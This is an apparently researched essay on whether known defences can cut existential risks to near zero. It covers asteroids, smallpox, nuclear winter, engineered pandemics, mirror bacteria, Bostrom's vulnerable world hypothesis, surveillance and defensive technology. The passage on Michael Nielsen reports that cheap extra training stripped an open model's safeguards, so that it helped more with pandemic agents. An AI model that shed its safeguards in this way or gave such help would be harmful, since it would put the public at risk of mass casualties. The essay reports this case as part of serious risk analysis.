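Few dangers can be eliminated entirely, so most plans combine several defences. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg sort these defences into prevention, response and resilience. Prevention stops a disaster from starting, response stops it from growing into a global catastrophe, and resilience keeps some people alive and able to rebuild if it becomes one. For a pandemic started by terrorists, prevention might mean controls on the sale of dangerous DNA, response might mean quarantine and vaccines, and resilience might mean remote communities that the disease never reaches.

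A disaster causes extinction only if it gets past all three layers, so its probability is

p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that the disaster starts, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that it then kills everyone. If each is 10%, p is 0.1%. Halving any of the three halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking which of them can be halved most often. The easy improvements in any layer soon run out, which is why they think a large budget should usually go to all three.

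This makes near-elimination look easy. If we improve each layer tenfold, from 10% to 1%, p falls a thousandfold, to 1 in a million. But the layers may not fail separately. Suppose there is a 1% chance of some event that defeats all three at once, such as a war in which one side releases a disease, destroys the other's hospitals and hunts down survivors. The probability of extinction is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 1.1%,

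which is eleven times higher than before. Improving every layer tenfold now lowers it only to 1.0001%. The common cause sets a floor of 1%, and the only way to get below it is to make the common cause itself less likely.

The formula p = c × g × e still holds in this example, because g and e are conditional on the earlier layers having failed. Once we include the common cause, c is 10.9%, g is 18% and e is 55%. Each failure makes the next one more likely, since it is evidence that the common cause is at work. Estimating g and e from ordinary disasters, where both are 10%, would therefore understate p. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out interactions between layers, but they describe two. A hostile group can plan around the places where people would try to survive, and one global catastrophe can weaken humanity's defences against the next.

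The framework also covers only extinction. Shelters can keep people alive, but they don't protect against a permanent dystopia, so part of existential risk would remain even if all three layers worked perfectly.

### Asteroids

A large asteroid does global damage as soon as it hits, so g is close to 1 and response can do very little. Most of the progress so far has been in prevention, mainly through searching for asteroids.

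80,000 Hours puts the long-run average chance of a kilometre-wide asteroid hitting Earth at about 1 in 5,000 per century. The chance for the coming century is lower because NASA estimates that surveys have found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and none of those is on course to hit Earth in the next hundred years. Oscar Fuentes-Muñoz and colleagues extended the calculation in 2023 and found no likely collision for a thousand years. The undiscovered 5% leave a risk of about 1 in 100,000 this century. If one such impact in ten would be an existential catastrophe, the existential risk is about 1 in a million, which matches Ord's figure.

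This is a twentyfold reduction, a little more than one order of magnitude. The reduction is larger for asteroids ten kilometres across, like the one that struck Yucatán, because surveys of them are practically complete. Comets from the outer solar system are harder, because astronomers may see them only a year or two before they arrive. Astronomers have also found fewer than half of the smaller asteroids, those at least 140 metres across, but one of these could destroy a region rather than a civilisation.

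If astronomers found a large asteroid on a collision course with Earth, we would have to deflect it. In September 2022, NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft of about 600 kilograms into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbital period by about 33 minutes, well over the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success.

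DART showed that people can deflect an asteroid, but its target was much smaller than the most dangerous ones. The impact changed the speed of Dimorphos by about 2.7 millimetres per second. An asteroid a kilometre wide has roughly 250 times the mass, so a similar impact would change its speed by about a hundredth of a millimetre per second. With ten years' warning, turning a hit into a miss would take a change of about a centimetre per second, roughly a thousand times as much. Several more decades of warning would reduce the change needed. Engineers could also use heavier spacecraft, many impacts or a nuclear explosion, but nobody has tested any of these on a large asteroid.

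Sagan and a fellow astronomer, Steven Ostro, argued in 1994 that deflection might increase the risk, because whoever can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. The natural risk is so small that even unlikely misuse could outweigh it. On Ord's figures, perfect deflection would remove at most a 1 in a million risk per century. If building the technology added a 1 in 100,000 chance per century that somebody used it to end civilisation, the risk from asteroids would be ten times higher than if nobody had built it.

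Misuse of a deflection system is unlikely, because aiming an asteroid at Earth requires much more precision than making one miss, it would take years, and other countries could watch it happen and push the asteroid back. A government that wanted to destroy its enemies could do it faster with nuclear missiles. Still, it's hard to be confident that the chance of misuse is below 1 in a million. Surveys provide most of the safety and add almost no risk of misuse, so it seems sensible to finish them first, and to build a powerful deflection system only if they find an object that needs deflecting.

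Known means can probably nearly eliminate asteroid risk, and they have almost done so for the largest asteroids. People would have to repeat the surveys that track asteroids, since small errors in the calculated orbits grow over the centuries. The main limitation is that removing this risk barely lowers the total, because it was tiny to begin with.

### Smallpox and the difference between control and eradication

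Smallpox is the clearest case of people removing a major danger completely. It was never an existential risk, but it killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. When the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967, there were still 10 to 15 million cases a year. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

The disease had several unusual weaknesses. It infected only humans, so it couldn't persist in animals. Nearly everyone who caught it developed a visible rash, which allowed health workers to find each case and vaccinate the people around it. And one dose of a cheap vaccine gave years of protection.

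Measles shows what happens when control stops short of eradication. Vaccination helped cut deaths by 87%, from about 800,000 in 2000 to about 107,000 in 2023. But health services have to vaccinate every new generation to keep deaths down, and the disease returns wherever they fall behind. Canada eliminated measles in 1998 but lost that status in November 2025, after an outbreak lasted a year. Eradicating smallpox, by contrast, ended both natural infections and the need for routine vaccination. This is a great advantage when a risk has to stay low for thousands of years.

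Yet the risk from smallpox isn't zero. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, a photographer named Janet Parker, who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught the virus and died. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still officially hold the virus. In 2014, staff at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of it in a storage room.

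Destroying every vial of smallpox would no longer be enough, because scientists have published the virus's genome. In 2006, the *Guardian* obtained segments of smallpox DNA by mail order, according to 80,000 Hours. A team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta later built horsepox, a close relative, from DNA fragments it had ordered, and published the work in 2018.

Eradication also left people more vulnerable to smallpox, because most countries stopped vaccinating by about 1980 and most people alive today have no immunity. A release of the virus is much less likely now than an outbreak was in 1967, but governments hold vaccine stocks partly because of this vulnerability. Known means nearly eliminated the risk of natural smallpox, but they left a small risk of accident or attack that depends on how many people can make the virus. Abolishing nuclear weapons would leave the same problem,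 since people would still know how to build them.

### Supervolcanoes

Nobody knows a practical way to prevent a supervolcano from erupting. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory have sketched a plan to cool the magma under Yellowstone by pumping water through the hot rock around it, but this would take many thousands of years and might set off an eruption.

Ord's estimate for supervolcanoes may also be too high. *The Precipice* gave the frequency of eruptions as large as Toba's, in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, as one in 80,000 years, but its *Errata* corrects this to one in 800,000 years, or about 1 in 8,000 per century. Ord left his estimate of existential risk at 1 in 10,000 because he had derived it from the correct figure. If that risk came only from Toba-sized eruptions, four out of five would have to destroy humanity's long-term potential, yet our ancestors survived Toba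 with stone tools. Smaller supereruptions are more frequent and may account for some of the risk, and modern civilisation may be more fragile than bands of hunters. Still, 1 in 10,000 looks more like an upper limit than a central estimate.

People almost everywhere would survive the eruption itself, but sulphur and ash in the upper atmosphere would block sunlight and ruin harvests for several years. Nuclear war or an asteroid impact could do the same, so the same food supplies would help against all three.

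### Nuclear war and nuclear winter

Aird records that Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war within a century at 5%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at 2%. Ord multiplied the two to get his figure of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. People could reduce this risk to 1 in a million by making a full-scale war ten times less likely, and making such a war a hundred times less likely to end humanity's potential.

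Prevention has a mixed record. The world's nuclear arsenals shrank from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, and no country has used one in war since 1945. But during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine ordered a nuclear strike on American ships, and according to 80,000 Hours it didn't happen because another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to agree. The reductions are also reversible, and in 2024 Ord expected stockpiles to rise again. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, was due to expire in February 2026 and could not be extended again. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had left the field.

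If prevention fails, most of the deaths might come from hunger. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere and starve more than five billion people. Other climate modellers think burning cities would produce much less soot. Even in the worst case, perhaps three billion people would survive, and Luke Oman, a climate scientist who has modelled the same amount of soot, put the chance that nobody would survive between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Ord's 2% is at least 200 times higher, partly because he also counts a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. There is far less evidence about whether civilisation would recover than there is about soot.

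Resilient foods are those that people could produce without normal sunlight. David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce proposed many of them in *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014). Paper mills could turn wood into sugar, factories could grow edible bacteria on natural gas, and farmers could move cold-tolerant crops towards the tropics. Seaweed is among the most promising. Florian Jehn and colleagues calculated in 2024 that seaweed farms could grow the equivalent of 45% of the world's food needs within 9 to 14 months of a nuclear war. Because seaweed contains so much iodine, people could eat only part of this directly, and the rest would become animal feed and fuel.

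These foods would probably save very many lives, but nobody has tried to expand production at close to the necessary speed. The calculations usually assume that ports, factories and international trade still work, which is more plausible after a volcanic eruption than after a nuclear war. War is a common cause, as in the earlier example, because it both starts the disaster and damages the means of feeding the survivors.

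Estimates of how much preparation could matter vary widely. Aird lists a 2018 model by Denkenberger in which the risk of full-scale nuclear war reduces humanity's future potential by 0.29% a year. Over a century that comes to about 25%, or 250 times Ord's figure. Part of the model is based on a survey Denkenberger sent to 31 researchers, of whom seven replied, including himself. When Anders Sandberg put his own assumptions into the model, the loss from nuclear war fell to 0.051% a year. For a 10% shortfall in world agriculture, the two versions' estimates of the loss differ by a factor of about 650. We can't know the benefit of resilient foods to within an order of magnitude while these inputs differ so much.

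Refuges are the last resort. The philosopher Karim Jebari has proposed underground shelters that are isolated, self-sufficient and always occupied. According to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, the philosopher Nick Beckstead replied that such shelters would add little, because submarine crews, isolated peoples and existing bunkers already offer some of the same protection. Islands may be better refuges. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson have argued that Australia, New Zealand and a few other island countries could feed themselves through a nuclear winter. This makes extinction less likely, but New Zealand imports most of its fuel and machinery, so it is less certain that it could rebuild industrial civilisation alone.

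The evidence supports a partial reduction in the risk from supervolcanoes and nuclear war. Food and refuges might nearly eliminate the risk that everybody starves, but not the risk of permanent collapse, and they don't make war any less likely.

### Engineered pandemics

Engineered pandemics are the largest named risk in Ord's table after AI. They are harder to prevent than nuclear attacks, because nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories, while a few people with doctorates in biology might be able to make a dangerous virus in an ordinary laboratory. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, that some technology may by default let small groups devastate civilisation, is a general form of this worry. Companies that sell DNA can screen orders, and governments can restrict experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but both measures fail if even one supplier or laboratory ignores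 them.

A fast epidemic can spread widely before a vaccine is ready. Ord notes that Covid vaccines were ready within a year, when experts had expected at least two, but the virus had spread around the world long before then. Someone designing a pathogen could also choose one that existing drugs and vaccines don't stop.

An attacker can't easily design a pathogen to get past physical barriers such as filters, which catch particles by size, whatever their genes. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who directs biosecurity grants at the foundation Coefficient Giving, based a plan on this idea in 2025. It combines protective equipment, cleaner air in buildings, early detection and rapid development of medicines. Essential workers would get reusable rubber respirators, which cost tens of dollars and keep for years in storage. They could then keep food, water and electricity running while everyone else stayed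 indoors with filtered air. The aim is to keep society working until medicines arrive, even if the pathogen is new.

Protective equipment can be good enough to stop a pandemic and still fail because people don't use it all the time. Suppose each infected person would normally infect six others, one fifth of them at home. Workplace rules in the United States assume that a properly fitted half-face respirator cuts exposure tenfold. If everyone wears one outside the home, each case causes 0.48 infections there and 1.2 at home, a total of 1.68, so the epidemic still grows. If air cleaning also cuts infections at home by two thirds, the total falls to 0.88 and the epidemic shrinks. But if people take their respirators off for a tenth of their contacts outside the home, the total rises to 1.3 and the epidemic grows again.

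Far-UVC light might reduce this dependence on behaviour. This ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, kills microbes but barely penetrates human skin or eyes, so lamps could run while people are in the room. In 2022, Ewan Eadie and colleagues tested it in a chamber the size of a small room while continuously spraying in bacteria. The lamps cut the number of live bacteria in the air by 98% within five minutes. Evidence from occupied buildings is weaker. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) tested an older type of germicidal ultraviolet lamp in Australian care homes and found no significant fall in their main measure of respiratory infections. The trial shows how much of the effect in a chamber can disappear in use, but it doesn't rule out the approach, because the lamps didn't cover every room in which residents met.

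Detection gives people time to put the barriers in place. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so a laboratory can spot an unknown virus in waste water or airport air. A sequence whose amount keeps doubling from sample to sample is a warning sign, possibly before anybody has symptoms. Ord particularly likes sequencing and air cleaning because they work against new pathogens, require little change in behaviour, reduce ordinary flu and are no use to an attacker.

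The difficulty so far has been getting governments to pay for them. Biosecurity experts expected a burst of spending after Covid, followed by neglect. According to Ord, even the burst didn't happen, and British and American spending on preparing for future pandemics was disappointing.

It's unclear how low known means could bring the risk. Estimates of its size differ widely. A 2017 estimate by Snyder-Beattie and Piers Millett works out to about a 1 in 5,000 existential risk per century from biowarfare and bioterrorism, against Ord's 1 in 30. There is a good case for a large reduction because the barriers rely on well-understood physics, but nobody has shown that a whole society can maintain them for months. An attacker might also release several pathogens at once, spread them through food or insects, or attack the power supply that runs the filters. The evidence supports partial reduction,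 possibly tenfold or more if governments build the whole system. On Ord's figures, a tenfold cut would leave a risk of 1 in 300, still more than his figures for nuclear war, climate change and environmental damage combined.

### Mirror life

Mirror bacteria could be much harder to stop. Many of the molecules of life can take two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed. None exists, but chemists have made mirror-image proteins and stretches of mirror DNA.

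In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the journal *Science* against building a mirror bacterium. Adamala had been working towards mirror cells herself, but stopped. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they may fail to detect or break down a mirror bacterium. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest it. It could therefore spread through soil and water as well as through people, animals and crops.

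The danger from mirror bacteria is uncertain, and nobody can settle the question by experiment without making them. A mirror bacterium would need food it could digest, and many natural nutrients have the wrong handedness for it, although some, such as glycerol, have no handedness. Ting Zhu, a biochemist who makes mirror-image molecules, has argued that mirror organisms are a distant prospect and that fear of them shouldn't stop useful research. Adamala and colleagues warn against making mirror organisms, but they also think such organisms are at least a decade away.

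If the warning is right, response and resilience would both be weak. Doctors might cure individual patients with antibiotics that have no handedness, or with mirror versions of existing ones, but nobody could treat all the world's forests and farmland. Respirators would filter out mirror bacteria as well as any others, but people would have to wear them indefinitely. People in refuges would have to stay sealed in and grow their own food for as long as the bacteria survived outside, which might be forever.

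In the formula, g and e would both be high. If each is 50%, the probability of extinction is a quarter of the probability that a dangerous mirror bacterium gets loose. To keep extinction risk from this source below 1 in a million per century, people would then have to keep the chance of a release below 4 in a million per century.

Prevention is unusually feasible at the moment, because making a mirror bacterium would take highly skilled teams years and hardly anyone has a reason to try. An agreement not to build one could bring the risk close to zero for now. The risk would stay that low only while the work remained difficult or the agreement held everywhere, and the number of laboratories able to do the work will probably grow. *The Precipice* did not list mirror life separately in 2020, so any risk from it fell under engineered pandemics or the 1 in 30 that Ord assigned to unforeseen dangers.

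## Testing prevention: where it stops working

Preventing a danger like mirror bacteria gets much harder as more people become able to create it. Suppose 10,000 people have the means to cause an existential catastrophe, and each has a one in a million chance per year of making an attempt that will succeed unless somebody stops it. The risk is then about 1% a year, and over a century it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^(10,000 × 100) ≈ 63%.

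Each of these people would have only a 1 in 20,000 chance of ever using this power, even if they held it for fifty years, so the danger comes from how many of them there are. If their number stays the same, the risk depends on the share of attempts that are stopped.

| Share of attempts stopped | Risk per century | Chance of surviving 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | practically 0 |
| 90% | 9.5% | 0.005% |
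| 99% | 1% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 99% |

In this example, only about one attempt would occur per century, so the authorities would need a 99.99% chance of stopping it to keep the risk to 1 in 10,000 per century. If the technology spreads and the number of capable people doubles every ten years, stopping 99.99% of attempts would still leave a risk of about 1% in the first century, a hundred times the target.

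### The urn of inventions

The number of people who could cause a catastrophe depends on what turns out to be easy to make, and nobody chooses that. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks luck, rather than care, explains why nobody has drawn a black one yet.

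His main illustration starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose it had needed only a piece of metal, two sheets of glass and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and each person he told could have told others. A government could have closed every physics department, but foreign scientists would have found the same method. Nobody could have collected all the glass in the world. If even one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people today.

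The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. The world is in this condition now, and it has three features:

- Preventive policing is limited. States can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
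- Global governance is limited. There is no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and governments act out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls this last group the apocalyptic residual.

By devastation Bostrom means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than twice that of both world wars and the 1918 flu combined. Humanity could still recover, so devastation in this sense isn't an existential catastrophe, and the hypothesis could be true while existential risk stayed low. Bostrom also defines a stronger version about existential catastrophe, which is the one relevant to whether existential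 risk can be reduced to near zero.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual brings it about | "Easy nukes": anyone can make a bomb from metal, glass and a battery |
| Type 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, gain an incentive to use their destructive power | "Safe first strike": whichever side attacks first with nuclear weapons escapes retaliation |
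| Type 2b | A great many people each gain from doing something slightly harmful | "Worse global warming": the same emissions warm the planet by 15 or 20°C |
| Type 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and well-meaning people set it off | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the Earth into strange matter |

A single group could kill billions with a pathogen, whereas it would take hundreds of attackers to devastate civilisation with easy nukes. Such a pathogen can therefore be a Type 1 vulnerability even if a semi-skilled team of five has to work for a year to make it.

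A first strike safe from retaliation came closer to being possible. Missile submarines helped stabilise the Cold War because neither side expected to find and sink all of the other's in a surprise attack. If the submarines had been easy to track, each side would have had reason to fire first in a crisis, if only because it feared the other would.

Strangelets are very unlikely, but physicists have made large errors about new weapons. In 1954, American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would yield 6 megatons, and 8 at most. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would contribute nothing.

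### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. People could restrict technological development, change the motives of those who might cause harm, build extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance.

Stopping technological development would require an end to inventive activity almost everywhere. Bostrom considers this unrealistic, and thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Giving up particular technologies makes more sense. He would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, for instance, because slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth making bombs easier to build.

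Changing people's motives might help when only a few governments have the dangerous power, but it does much less when anyone could have it. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%. In the example of the 10,000 people, halving their number cuts the risk per century much more, from 63% to 39%. His estimate is lower because he doesn't assume he knows how many attackers a black ball would need. It might be one person or many thousands, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. If there are 8,000 willing people, halving that number helps only if the technology needs between 4,000 and 8,000 of them, so it removes about 8% of the risk. On the same assumption, removing 99% of them would still leave about half the risk.

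Narrower measures also have gaps. Secrecy fails when somebody else makes the same discovery. Controls on materials fail when the ingredients are already widely available, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. One laboratory's caution achieves little if a less careful one later does the same work.

That leaves policing and governance, which cover different dangers. Preventive policing can stop individuals but not a government that wants to strike first, and Bostrom thinks stronger control at home might even make wars between states worse. Global governance can restrain governments. Some dangers need both, because one country that refuses to police its citizens puts everybody at risk. If a perfect system covered 9,990 of the 10,000 capable people and the other ten lived in a country that hadn't joined, the risk would still be 0.1% per century, ten times the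 target, and higher if would-be attackers moved there.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what sufficient policing might look like. Everybody wears a "freedom tag", a necklace fitted with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can ask the wearer for an explanation or send a drone. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

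Bostrom's passage is easy to mistake for a proposal. The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* calls his plan a one-size-fits-all antidote, and a reader replied that Bostrom himself goes on to discuss the dangers of surveillance and world government. He chose the Orwellian name on purpose. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He concludes that the hypothesis gives us one reason to want stronger policing and governance, and he declines to judge whether the reasons against are stronger. He has narrow powers in mind, which would stop acts that nearly everyone condemns and settle the few disputes between states that could devastate civilisation. For now, he suggests modest steps, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and better protection for whistleblowers.

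He is less modest about how such powers might arise. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be satisfactory in theory if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on the rest of the world in an emergency.

### Whether the cure is safe

A government that could stop every attempt at mass murder could probably also stop every attempt to remove it, so surveillance might lead to a permanent dystopia. Surveillance therefore lowers the total risk only if it reduces the risk from attackers by more than it increases the risk from the people running it.

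Suppose a worldwide system cuts the risk in the opening example from 63% to 0.01% per century, but carries a 1% chance per century of permanent tyranny. The total risk falls to about 1%, which is an enormous improvement but still a hundred times the target. If the risk from attackers were only 0.5% without the system, the system would double the total. Nobody knows which of these worlds we live in. If the alternative to the 63% world is one with no such attackers, the system lowers the average risk for the century as long as the chance that we live in the 63% world is more than about 1.6%. On such numbers, Bostrom has a good case that the system would reduce the risk, but not to near zero.

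The 1% is invented, and the true figure might be higher. Democracies already misuse much weaker tools. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) cites a European Parliament inquiry that found many cases of democratic governments using spyware against their own citizens. The EA Forum post *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* argues against worldwide surveillance because it would make totalitarian lock-in more likely, though its author admits writing it quickly and without much confidence.

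To limit abuse, Bostrom suggests that a system could require several independent parties to approve each use, and could show officials only the information they legitimately need. He also suggests that a careful system built in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny by pre-empting a worse one built in a panic. Both are possible, but nobody has tried such safeguards on anything like this scale, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists surveillance with minimal risk of abuse among the questions that still need research. An approval process slow enough to prevent abuse may also be too slow to stop an attack that takes hours to prepare.

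False alarms are another problem. If the authorities watch only the 10,000 capable people and wrongly accuse one innocent person in 10,000 each year, they make one false accusation a year. With one real attempt a century, that is a hundred innocent people accused for every attacker, the same ratio that Bostrom thinks the public would accept for imprisonment after losing a few great cities. But if the ingredients are in every kitchen, they have to watch all eight billion people, and the same error rate produces 800,000 false accusations a year. Officers in the Panopticon could resolve many of these by asking the wearer a question. Still, people who deal with hundreds of thousands of false alarms tend to stop taking alarms seriously, including the rare real one.

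Governments also probably wouldn't agree to any of this in time. During the Cold War all sides accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. The Montreal Protocol on ozone is a more encouraging precedent, but it didn't require governments to give up weapons. Public support would probably come only after a disaster or two. By then it might be too late, because a surveillance system takes years to build and a dangerous recipe can spread online in days. Bostrom therefore considers building the system early and leaving most of it switched off. He concedes that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on.

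### Building the defences first

An alternative is to leave people free and make attacks harder. The principle of differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002, is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. It can work even if people will eventually invent everything possible, because the order still matters. A city that fits air filters before anyone can design a new virus is safer than one that fits them afterwards. If a danger adds risk every month until a defence is ready, delaying the danger by even a month helps.

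Economists have modelled both sides of this. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a harmful technology may become safe as people learn to manage it, and this happens more slowly once the technology is in wide use. Introducing it slowly therefore gives people time to fix its harms as well as time to discover them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes a case for speed. Large organisations, which mostly want protection, use the newest science, while small hostile groups use science that is some years old. Faster progress widens the gap between them. If capabilities grow at a rate g and small groups are T years behind, the ratio of defensive to offensive capability is

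(s/o) × (1 + g)^T,

where s and o measure how readily science produces each kind. With a lag of twenty years, raising growth from 2% to 4% a year raises the ratio from 1.5 to 2.2 times s/o.

AI could shrink this advantage by giving small groups some fraction x of the capabilities they would otherwise lack. The ratio then becomes

(s/o) ÷ [(1 − x)/(1 + g)^T + x].

If x is a half, the same increase in growth raises the ratio only from 1.2 to 1.4 times s/o, and no rate of growth can raise it above 2 times s/o. In general, the limit is 1/x times s/o. The model doesn't convert this ratio into a probability of catastrophe, but it suggests that faster science alone won't reduce the risk to near zero if small groups can use much of that science.

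Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has developed the best-known version of the defensive approach, which he calls d/acc (decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration). According to 80,000 Hours, his 2023 essay setting it out inspired the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First to launch a programme for companies building defensive technology. In *d/acc* (2025) he imagines a pandemic in 2042. Pocket testers detect the virus in a room's air, and clinics everywhere can make the vaccine from published instructions. Filtered air has cut transmission so much that the outbreak dies away even though only about 60% of people follow the basic precautions.

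Buterin argues against the freedom tag, saying that central authorities are often the source of the danger. Several major governments funded research that made viruses more dangerous, which he says may have caused Covid, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne. The origin of Covid remains in dispute, but his point doesn't depend on it. A world authority with no rival would have nobody to correct its mistakes.

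Critics of d/acc doubt that defences can cover everything. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is pessimistic because defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, which it calls a very strong requirement. For example, filters can't protect farmland from mirror bacteria. Bostrom warns that for some technologies, attack may stay easier than defence even when both are as advanced as they can be, in which case getting the defence first only delays the danger. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) also doubts that countries could coordinate well enough to slow the dangerous technologies down.

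The objection Buterin himself found most compelling is that superintelligence might arrive within about six years, too soon to build all these defences. He replies that he would support legal liability for harm done with AI and, if that weren't enough, a way to halt most large-scale computing for a year or two.

Defensive technology still looks like the best place to start. It carries far less risk of tyranny than surveillance, and much of it, like clean air, is worth having anyway. But it will probably reduce some risks a great deal and others hardly at all.

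### Why aligned AI would leave dangerous knowledge in place

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that aligning AI would not remove most existential risk, because the danger lies in what people can find out. He calls a cheap and simple way to end humanity a "recipe for ruin". Nobody knows of one. In an earlier essay on the vulnerable world hypothesis, Nielsen (2023) treats whether such recipes exist as a question about nature and technology that people should judge separately from AI. If they do exist, a superintelligence that speeds up science might find them in a few years instead of centuries.

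Some people would use one. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including trained scientists, and its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. Nielsen quotes a historian who says police found enough of the nerve gas sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed only dozens, largely because it carried them out badly. Nielsen worries that a superintelligence could give such a group the skill it lacked.

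An aligned AI would not necessarily refuse to help. If it reliably does what its developers intend, it is only as safe as those developers, and there will be many of them. Armed forces won't want a system that withholds knowledge about weapons, and some open-source groups object to such limits on principle. Safeguards are also cheap to remove once a model is public. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful with pandemic agents. The same knowledge is often both useful and dangerous. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also contributed to the development of nuclear weapons.

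Nielsen thinks the best objection is that institutions will adapt as they did to earlier dangers, this time with superintelligence to help them. He agrees that this works well for most inventions, but it fails if the dangerous capability arrives faster than institutions can respond, or if attack is much easier than defence. He can't show that either will happen, because nobody knows what a superintelligence would discover. He does show that one company's aligned AI wouldn't protect the world from a different AI, or from a recipe that has already leaked. He allows one exception, in which a single organisation with an aligned superintelligence achieves total dominance, but that again creates a risk of tyranny.

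He also claims that alignment research has probably made extinction more likely, because it makes AI easier to sell and so brings superintelligence sooner. This claim is much weaker, since it holds only if the harm from faster progress outweighs the benefit of AI systems that don't turn on their makers, and he estimates neither.

### How to tell which limit a plan has reached

A prevention plan can fail because nobody has recognised a hazard, because too many people could cause harm, because enforcement doesn't stop all of them, or because the plan is itself dangerous. More money or stricter rules may help with one of these problems and do nothing for another.

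Some hazards are recognized only late, as mirror life was in 2024. When this keeps happening, stricter inspection won't help much, because the inspectors don't know what to look for. *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, proposes mapping possible technologies to show in advance which ones are dangerous. That seems worth trying, although attackers could use the map too.

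The sign of too many potential attackers is that an attack takes less money, skill and time than it used to. A regulator could estimate every year how many people in the world could make a given pathogen. If the estimate rises from 50 to 5,000, the risk has risen about a hundredfold, even though nobody has broken a rule. The remedy is to restrict general access to the tools. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that laboratories don't need their own synthesis machines.

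Imperfect enforcement is a different problem, because it lets through people whom the rules already cover. Regulators can measure it by sending DNA companies fake orders for forbidden sequences and counting how many the companies fill. This would soon reveal a failure rate of one in ten, but to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, regulators would need about 30,000 fake orders without a single failure. Real attackers would also try harder than the testers to avoid notice.

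A preventive measure itself causes harm when officials use emergency powers for ordinary purposes, when a pathogen escapes from a laboratory that was studying how to stop it, or when controls create new enemies. Ćirković warns that heavier surveillance and policing could radicalise people. His title refers to a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after the state persecutes her family. If surveillance halves the share of attacks that get through but doubles the number of people who want to attack, the risk from attackers stays the same and surveillance adds a risk of tyranny.

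## Judging whether wealth and safety spending would bring the risk down

Governments would have to force much of this policing on people who might resist it. A more hopeful argument is that people will buy safety willingly once they are rich enough. Rich countries already spend more than poor ones on clean air and safe workplaces. If they treated existential risk the same way, the risk could fall without any decisive invention or world government.

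### Aschenbrenner's model

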